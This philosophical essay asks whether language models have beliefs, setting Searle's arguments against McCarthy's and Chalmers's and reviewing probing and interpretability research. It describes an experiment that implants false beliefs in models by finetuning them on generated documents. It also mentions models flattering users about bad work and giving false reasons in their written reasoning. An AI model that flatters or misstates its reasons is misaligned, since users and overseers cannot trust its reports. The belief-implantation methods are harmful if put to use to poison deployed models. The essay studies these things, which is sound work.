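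Chalmers parodied the argument from syntax with one about baking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. This reasoning fails because a cook who follows a recipe does something to real ingredients. A computer running a program is likewise a physical machine in which one event causes another. The parody is a good answer to anyone who argues only from the abstractness of programs. But it also fits Searle's view that the material matters, since following the recipe with sand instead of flour will not produce a cake.

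Searle accused his opponents of a kind of dualism, because they thought that what is mental about the mind has no essential connection with the brain. This is unfair to most functionalists, who think that minds could be made of different materials and still be physical, just as doorstops can be made of wood or iron.

### Must a belief be able to become conscious?

By 1990 Searle had a more specific proposal about what machines lack. In *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* he defended the *connection principle*, which holds that an unconscious state is mental only if it could, in principle, become conscious. A sleeping woman's belief that Paris is in France counts as mental because she can call it to mind when she wakes, but the brain's control of digestion doesn't count because it could never become conscious. If the principle is true, a machine that could never be conscious could never have a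 belief, however well organised it was.

Searle argued for it from the fact that people always think of a thing in some particular way. A man who knows no chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, although water is H₂O. Searle called this feature of a mental state its *aspectual shape*. He held that neither the man's behaviour nor his neurons, described simply as neurons, settle which of the two he wants. Only conscious thought settles it, so an unconscious desire has an aspectual shape only because it could become conscious.

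A functionalist will deny that functional organisation leaves open whether a man wants water or H₂O. He goes to the tap when he is thirsty, but if someone offers him "H₂O" he looks puzzled and asks what it is. The two desires therefore have different roles, even though they are about the same liquid. Searle might reply that these roles can always be reinterpreted. That would bring back the dispute over rival readings of symbols, and appealing to consciousness would not obviously settle it.

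Block attacked the phrase "in principle". Searle had allowed that people might have an unconscious desire for water even if a blockage in the brain kept it from ever becoming conscious, because the same brain state produces conscious thirst in other people. Block's example was a dialect of English whose speakers pronounce a hard *g* in "finger" but not in "singer". If they learn a new verb, "to bling", they will say "blinger" without the hard *g*, so they seem to follow a rule they are not aware of. Block imagined another species who have the same brain state but are aware of the rule. By Searle's reasoning, the English speakers merely have a blockage and their rule is mental, so the principle would exclude very little.

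Block also distinguished two senses of "conscious". A state may be conscious because there is something it is like to be in it, or because the person can use it in reasoning and report it. A machine could be conscious in the second sense by having the right connections between its parts, and functionalists could accept this. So Searle needed the first sense, and he replied that he did not recognise the second. But it is much less clear why every belief should need a link to consciousness in the first sense.

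The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that counts against a link between conscious experience and understanding. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you correctly answer 12, but your conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If conscious experience determines what you understood, you misunderstood the question but answered it correctly. If this happened with every sum you were ever asked, it would be strange to insist that you had never understood any of them. The role your mental states play in getting the answers right seems a better guide to what you understood.

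### A wall that runs a word processor

In 1980 Searle said in passing that the brain is a digital computer because everything is. In the 1990s he turned this into a separate argument. He claimed that the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern in their movements has the same formal structure as WordStar, an early word processor. On this view, the wall is running WordStar if someone interprets it that way. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer, and that scientists could discover how the brain uses oxygen but not that it computes. He said he should have seen this obvious point ten years earlier.

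If Searle was right that a wall can run WordStar, the computational form of functionalism has a serious problem. The wall would also run the program for understanding Chinese, and every other program small enough to fit. According to this form of functionalism, it would then have whatever beliefs any of those programs could give it.

Chalmers replied that running a program takes more than a sequence of states that someone can label to match it. The states must cause one another in the right way, so that if the input or the state had been different, the system would have done what the program prescribes for that case. For example, a lamp with a push button has two states, on and off. Pressing the button switches it to the other state a second later, and otherwise it stays as it is. If a wall's molecules are in a new arrangement each second, someone could label four seconds of arrangements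 to match the lamp's states, but the labels would not make the wall respond as the lamp would if the button were pressed at a different time.

| Second | Button | Lamp | Arrangement of the wall | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressed | Off | w₁ | "Off" |
| 2 | Not pressed | On | w₂ | "On" |
| 3 | Pressed | On | w₃ | "On" |
| 4 | Not pressed | Off | w₄ | "Off" |

If "off" means w₁ or w₄ and "on" means w₂ or w₃, the wall goes through the same states as the lamp. But if nobody had pressed the button in the first second, the lamp would have stayed off, while the wall, which has no connection with the button, would still have moved on to w₂, which is labelled "on". The wall therefore does not follow the lamp's rule. Its history matches the lamp's only because someone chose labels to make it match, and that person will have to look at the lamp again to choose a label for the fifth second.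 McCarthy had made the same complaint about reading Chinese conversation as stock-market predictions, where the dictionary has to grow with the text.

Searle was right about observers to the extent that people choose which features of the lamp to call its states, but they do not choose whether it would have stayed off. Searle gave a good example in his 1990 reply to critics, while setting out a view that he went on to question. One can explain what a computer is doing by saying that it is running the text editor vi and not emacs. If every object ran every program, the computer would be running both, and saying that it was running vi would explain nothing.

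It may still seem odd that what a system believes now depends on what it would have done in a situation that never arose. This worry is serious for pain, which seems to be entirely present while it lasts, but less serious for belief. To say that Anna believes it is raining is partly to say what she would do if she had to go out, and this can be true even if she stays in bed all day.

Chalmers found that his first condition was still too easy to meet. An object containing only a clock and a dial could satisfy it for any simple machine without inputs. So he also required a system's states to have parts, with each part depending on particular other parts as the program describes. This gives the functionalist the distinction she needed for Block's stored conversations. In a program that records what it has heard, one part of the memory holds the fact that the restaurant closes on Mondays. Changing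 that part would change the program's later answers about lunch, opening hours and locked doors. Block's machine has no such part, so to make it forget about the restaurant, its programmers would have to rewrite every conversation in which the restaurant might come up again.

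## Do today's language models have beliefs?

In a draft letter of December 1989, McCarthy imagined a scientist matching a machine's inner states with beliefs and goals. He admitted that he could not yet put the idea to Searle as a challenge, because nobody could build a system that would "carry out a sensible general conversation". If somebody did, he expected the scientist's interpretation to be very nearly the only one that worked. He thought that finding another working interpretation that was substantially different would be about as likely as all the air in a room collecting at one end.

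Chatbots such as ChatGPT now hold such conversations, and when a company publishes its model, anyone can examine every number in it. Researchers have therefore begun to do what McCarthy's scientist did. By his standards, their results support ascribing some beliefs to these systems, though the systems meet those standards only in some respects.

### A rule book that nobody wrote

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a model that receives the words "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a long series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" reflects the "New" before it. A small network then transforms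 each list separately. From the last list in the last layer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana". The system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text.

Engineers do not write the rules for these calculations. They show the model the beginning of a passage and slightly adjust its *weights*, the numbers that govern its calculations, so that the real next token would get a higher probability. After the later training on people's ratings, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates as it processes a text, change with every text.

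Searle's man could do all of this with a pencil. He would need only arithmetic and a table giving the first list of numbers for each token, and he would never learn that Louisiana is a place. For a model with 70 billion weights, working nonstop at one multiplication a second, he would take more than 2,200 years to produce each token. But Searle thought size and speed made no difference, and a language model is a program in exactly his sense.

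Language models are less like a rule book than McCarthy expected. He recommended keeping a program's facts separate from its procedures, and anyone who read the Yale program SAM could find its restaurant script. Nobody can find restaurants' opening hours by reading a language model's weights. McCarthy also distinguished machines whose structure is known from things whose structure people hardly know. Language models fall between the two, because researchers know every weight of a published model but have little idea what most of the weights do.

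### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450 °F

It is usually hard to tell which training texts gave a model a particular opinion. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by giving models false information themselves. They then measured how far it spread and how well it lasted, which they called *belief depth*.

One of their 24 false claims was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F (232 °C) instead of 350 °F (177 °C). Some were invented news, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022, and others were plausible technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most absurd included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

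Slocum and colleagues tried three ways of implanting each claim, mostly in Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. They stated the claim in the instructions at the start of a conversation, edited particular weights, or used *synthetic document finetuning*. For the last method, they had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim was true. They then trained Llama further on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

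Asking the model for the right baking temperature would show little, because it could have learned to repeat the answer by rote. So the researchers also set tasks in which the claim mattered but the prompt didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens, which wear differently at higher temperatures. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

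The documents and the instructions both made the model's code, advice and estimates mostly fit the false claim, except when the claim was among the most absurd. Editing the weights often changed how the model handled one consequence of a claim but not the others.

Slocum and colleagues challenged both the model that had only received instructions and the one trained on documents. They told each model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The model that had only received instructions often gave up the claim, while the one trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent.

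### McCarthy's criteria, one at a time

McCarthy wanted a machine's beliefs to be as consistent as possible, so a belief should stay the same when the wording changes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) notes that models reliably give the right answer on many subjects, which suggests a true belief. He adds that a model which always gives the same wrong answer seems to have a false one. On other subjects, the answer depends on the wording of the question. Chalmers compares this with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, in which a person has no definite belief but leans one way or the other in different circumstances.

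In 2022 researchers edited a model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Editing weights is a crude method, so this may show more about the edit than about ordinary models. Llama was also inconsistent after training on the documents about the inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

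McCarthy did not demand complete consistency, and a student may use a formula in an exam that she would reject if asked to defend it. But we can say that she forgot what she knows, and expect her to be embarrassed when someone points it out. When a model gives two conflicting answers, it is less clear which one to treat as the lapse.

Beliefs should also change in a reasonable way, and not too fast. Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish two ways a model's beliefs might change. Training can change them by altering the weights, and a conversation can change them for as long as it lasts. If a user mentions that a restaurant has started opening on Mondays, the model can use this when it suggests a day for dinner. It will not do so in a new conversation unless the surrounding software has saved a note and supplies it. A person who forgot each day's news overnight would be seriously ill, but she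 would still have had beliefs during the day.

The cake experiment makes it harder to say what counts as reasonable. Slocum and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering, on the false documents. More reasoning made hardly any difference. In one case the model acknowledged that 350 °F was common advice and still settled on 450 °F. It had just learned from thousands of documents that agreed with one another, and was offered only arguments against them. A person who had read the same documents might have seemed just as stubborn.

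The smart oven is good evidence that a language model can meet McCarthy's next criterion, that a machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. The false temperature appeared in a program that was supposed to work, not just in a remark about baking. But it is hard to say what the model's goals are. A researcher can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar if one of them happens and letting her choose the event. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody can pay a language model, and that it might not care about money if somebody could.

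In 2024 they could also say that models did no long-term planning and acted only by producing text, but that is out of date. Dung and Thormann (2026) mention systems that write code and, increasingly, guide competent behaviour outside language. An observer can learn more from a system that carries out a long task, because she can see what it does when one of its supposed beliefs turns out to be false. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, still leave open whether models have stable dispositions to act. They think the behaviour of models in games suggests, but does not prove, that models have real plans.

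According to McCarthy, we should take a machine to believe what it asserts unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. This criterion is hard to apply to language models, because engineers train them partly to give answers that people like. Suppose a model tells a poet that his dreadful poem is good. One observer says that the model wants to be honest and believes the poem is good, while another says that it wants to please and believes the poem is dreadful. Both accounts fit the answer equally well, much as a thermostat's behaviour still fits if we swap its beliefs and also change its goal.

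A task in which flattery has no use, such as choosing poems for an anthology that the poet will never see, can separate the two accounts. The oven test is similar because the person who wants the code has expressed no opinion about cakes. The model's explanations of its own reasons are poorer evidence. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others, which found that when models write out their reasoning, they often give false reasons for their answers. This also counts against ascribing many introspective beliefs to them, though McCarthy required those only sometimes, and people too are often wrong about why they did something.

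A well-known set of experiments tested a different ability, recognizing what someone else believes. Suppose a user writes that she believes cakes bake at 450 °F, then asks whether she believes it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) found that models were right 80.7% of the time on tasks about a third person's beliefs, but only 54.4% on tasks about the speaker's own. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. When the speaker's belief was false instead of true, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. Both were older models even then, so newer ones may do better.

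These results show that models can be bad at recognising what other people believe, not that models have no beliefs. A model that replies "no, cakes bake at 350 °F" has answered a question about cakes instead of one about the user, but it has still applied what it learned about cakes. Small children make similar mistakes, and people don't conclude that children have no beliefs. McCarthy would have counted such a model among the many machines that have beliefs but few or no beliefs about beliefs.

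### Finding an Othello board inside a network

All this evidence comes from what models write. McCarthy's scientist also looked inside the machine. Researchers look inside language models with a *probe*, a simple classifier they train to read one piece of information from a model's activations.

The best-known early success was with Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The researchers trained a language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. The researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

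This is impressive, but as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, it does not show that the network itself keeps track of a board. If the activations merely preserved the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could still learn during its own training how moves change the board, and then work out the position from the list. The probe would then be supplying the board. Even if the activations did contain the position, the network might not use it to produce its moves. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her wrist, though that information plays no part in how the wrist works.

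To test whether the network used its information about the board, the researchers changed activations that indicated a black disc on a certain square so that they indicated a white one. The network then produced moves that suited the altered board. It did this even for positions that no legal game can reach, so it was not simply recalling games it had seen. If the activations had only matched the board without the network using them, changing them would not have affected its moves in this way.

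Goldstein and Levinstein add two qualifications. Later research found that Othello-GPT relies on a patchwork of rules of thumb as well as a model of the board. The rules of Othello also resemble a grammar that permits some sequences of moves and forbids others, so a network could master them without being able to represent ovens or restaurants.

Researchers have since traced longer chains of causes in a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reported in 2025 that it answered some questions by combining separately stored facts, which is close to McCarthy's requirement that a system believe some of the obvious consequences of its beliefs. They also found that many of the same internal features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and that separate parts of the model handled the translation at the end. The model's answers in different languages therefore partly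 share a source, as one would expect if they expressed the same belief.

### Probes for truth

A belief about cakes has no board to look for, so several groups tried to find a more general pattern in the activations, one that marks whether a model takes a sentence to be true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes sorted the true ones from the false ones with high accuracy.

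Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences contained the word "not". When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as tossing a coin. It stayed low even when they trained the probes on some other sentences with "not". So the probes had learned something that went along with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself. They suggest that such a property might be, for example, whether a claim is easy to verify online or whether most Westerners believe it.

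They concluded that high accuracy on one set of sentences is too weak a test, and proposed four standards for a *belief-like representation*:

1. *Accuracy*: on subjects where one would expect the model to be right, what the probe reads should mostly be true.
2. *Coherence*: the readings should fit together logically, and should not change when a sentence says the same thing in other words.
3. *Uniformity*: the same method of reading should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
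4. *Use*: the model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it decides what to write.

A representation can meet these standards to varying degrees. Coherence and use are close to McCarthy's criteria of consistency and rational action. Accuracy is a standard he left out, and it rules out the thermostat with swapped beliefs. The standards give less guidance on how beliefs should change. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring stability over time, but left this for later because there were hardly any methods for measuring it.

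They illustrate use with an imaginary experiment. Someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. The experimenter alters the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the probe classifies it as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation. Real cases are harder than this one or Othello, because how a belief affects action depends on what the believer wants. An honest adviser and a swindler would both benefit from true beliefs about umbrellas, but they would give different advice.

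In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found evidence against uniformity. The pattern distinguishing true from false sentences about cities could differ from the pattern for the same sentences with "not" in them. A model might therefore track truth in different ways for different kinds of sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that such a model would have beliefs in some sense. Their main reason for requiring uniformity is practical, since without it nobody would know where to look for the model's beliefs about a new subject.

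Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions, then applied them to the false claims they had implanted. After Llama was trained on the documents, the probes mostly classified its activations for the false claims as true and its activations for the correct facts as false. The same happened when the researchers merely stated a false claim in the instructions, yet Llama often abandoned claims given this way when someone challenged it. The probes may therefore have detected what the conversation so far treated as true, which the model does not always maintain when challenged.

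A harder test showed a difference between the two methods. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and included 20 true facts that it had already learned. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to tell the false from the true, then tested it on the one left out. The probe caught most of the false claims. But when the model had learned the claims from documents, the probe missed all the invented news from after the model's original training and three of the five invented events from before it. The probes found no simple pattern that distinguished those claims from what the model had learned in the ordinary way.

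Even where the probe detected an implanted claim, Slocum and colleagues warn against inferring that the model disbelieved it. The documents they generated contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that. The experiment is also limited as evidence about belief, because it measures whether an implanted claim behaves like the model's other information. If Llama does not believe that Paris is in France, then treating the cake claim the same way does not show that it believes the cake claim.

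### What philosophers make of the evidence

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the most generous view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, Cappelen and Dever argue directly that because models can answer questions and make suggestions, they have beliefs and desires. People ordinarily judge whether someone has beliefs and desires in this way, and McCarthy would have approved of starting from clear everyday cases. Searle, though, would not have agreed that a program answers a question in the sense that a person does.

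Goldstein and Levinstein consider five conditions that philosophers have proposed for mental representation: that inner states carry information about the world, cause what the system does, take part in ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, or result from some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. But they think belief also requires dispositions to act, so they conclude that language models represent the world but that it is still uncertain whether they believe anything.

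Critics often object that a language model only predicts the next word. In 2022 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote that for this reason a model without additional machinery does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction rather than truth, but people came to have many true beliefs because these helped their ancestors to reproduce. Training a model to predict text could likewise produce states that track the truth. This reply defeats the objection, but only evidence like that from Othello-GPT can show that such states have in fact developed.

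Shanahan later developed a different account with McDonell and Reynolds in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They propose that a chatbot plays a character, so people can use familiar psychological words for what it does, even when it appears to deceive them, without ascribing to the model human characteristics that it lacks. On this account, a chatbot that says it is certain about something is playing a character who is certain.

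Chalmers wants research to proceed without first settling what counts as a real belief. He proposes to study *generalized propositional attitudes*, which are like beliefs and goals but do not require a mind. His simplest example, which could have come from McCarthy, is a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal that it should be 70. The long-term aim would be *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning the game and the judgment, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square will win. Such a log would amount to McCarthy's belief predicate, filled in as the machine runs, with a measure of confidence added.

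Chalmers also thinks that people use the word "belief" for several related things, and that disputes over which is the real one are partly verbal. He is probably right about much of the quarrel over thermostats. His proposal is less likely to satisfy someone who wants to know whether a chatbot believes what it tells her the way a friend does. Current methods are also far from producing a thought log. Researchers usually have to decide in advance which statement to test for, and it is unclear whether probes that detect beliefs can also detect goals.

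### Who would the believer be?

When McCarthy ascribed beliefs to a thermostat, it was clear which machine he meant, but it is unclear what exactly would have the beliefs ascribed to a chatbot. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists four candidates that Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" of it spread over several machines, and the thread of a single conversation. On the role-play account, the character the chatbot plays could be another.

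| Candidate | What makes it plausible | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as given by its weights | It contains what training put there, and is the same for every user | It does not change when a user tells it something |
| The hardware | It does the physical work | One machine can serve many conversations, and one conversation can move between machines |
| A single conversation | It includes what the user has said and how the model has answered | It may last only a few minutes |
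| The character | Its answers express one point of view | The same conversation can contain several characters |

Suppose one user tells a chatbot that a restaurant closes on Mondays, another tells it that the restaurant is open every day, and the chatbot advises each accordingly. If the model's weights were the believer, they would hold contradictory beliefs, even though neither remark changed them. Treating each conversation as a separate believer avoids the contradiction. The same reasoning was used to attribute separate sets of beliefs to the man in the Chinese Room and to the process he carries out.

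Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, draws a similar conclusion. He argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He ascribes *quasi-beliefs* to this entity, meaning that it behaves in a way people can interpret as having beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are real. Congdon objects that one must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. Anyone who wants to answer Searle must decide, but an engineer trying to predict what a chatbot will do next does not need to.

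It still makes sense to attribute some beliefs to the weights. Chalmers distinguishes beliefs that are active at the moment from those that a person has even while asleep. He would look for the first kind in a network's activations and the second in its weights. The cake experiment fits this distinction. Instructions affect only the conversation in which they appear, whereas training on documents changes the weights, and therefore every later conversation. It seems natural to say that the model believes cakes bake at 450 °F, and that a particular conversation believes the restaurant is open on Mondays.

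Role-play also makes it hard to tell what, if anything, a language model believes. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play an astronomer in the year 1500, and it says that the Sun goes round the Earth. Nobody would ascribe that belief to the model. If asked to step out of the part, the chatbot will say that the Earth goes round the Sun, as an actor would. But the actor would be giving his own opinion, whereas on the role-play account the chatbot may be playing another part, that of a helpful assistant.

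Slocum and colleagues' challenges show that some claims disappear when a model steps out of a role, as an actor's lines do, while others remain. Claims that survive a change of role, an argument and a new conversation are better candidates for beliefs, even if the model is always speaking as some character. Even if the assistant is itself a permanent role, its claims count as beliefs by McCarthy's criteria if that role guides everything the system says and does, whoever is asking.

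### Why the same findings move only one side

Someone who accepts McCarthy's approach should be more willing to ascribe a belief to a model if the belief shows up in answers to differently worded questions and in the code the model writes, and if altering the matching activations changes both. The cake experiment comes close to this, though Slocum and colleagues read the activations without altering them. She should be less willing if the model answers each wording using a separate rule of thumb, because then a list of the rules would describe the model better than a list of beliefs. Nobody has properly tested McCarthy's prediction that there would be only one good interpretation. That would require trying hard to construct a rival set of beliefs and goals that predicted a model's behaviour equally well.

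None of these results has to change the mind of a follower of Searle. Searle granted from the beginning that a program might answer as well as a native speaker, so better answers don't count against his argument. Nor do the probes, since his follower can say that researchers find information in the activations as they might find it in the rings of a tree. The altered Othello boards seem a stronger challenge, because they show that the network uses the states the probes read. But the man in Searle's room could carry out that experiment too. If someone passed him a slip telling him to replace one number with another, he would redo the sums and produce different moves, still without knowing that there was a board.

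The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Searle repeating in 2010 that a description of a program leaves out the biological powers by which brains cause thought. Probes and altered activations only add detail to such a description, so they will not persuade his followers. The philosophical surveys will not persuade them either. Goldstein and Levinstein mainly consider theories that explain representation by physical processes such as causation and selection. They set aside theories that base it on conscious experience, because it is difficult to say whether a machine has any, but a follower of Searle will think that this leaves out what matters most.

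A defender of McCarthy could again object that Searle infers that the whole system lacks something because the man in the room lacks it. The experiments make this objection more concrete, because researchers can now identify the states that would be the system's beliefs and show what they do. But the experiments do not show that a state that functions as a belief is therefore a belief.

For the same reason, a follower of Searle cannot use the models' failures as evidence that they lack beliefs. Searle's argument would apply just as much to a model that never made a mistake. Under McCarthy's criteria, a model has a weaker claim to beliefs if it contradicts itself about gravity or puts the Eiffel Tower in two cities.
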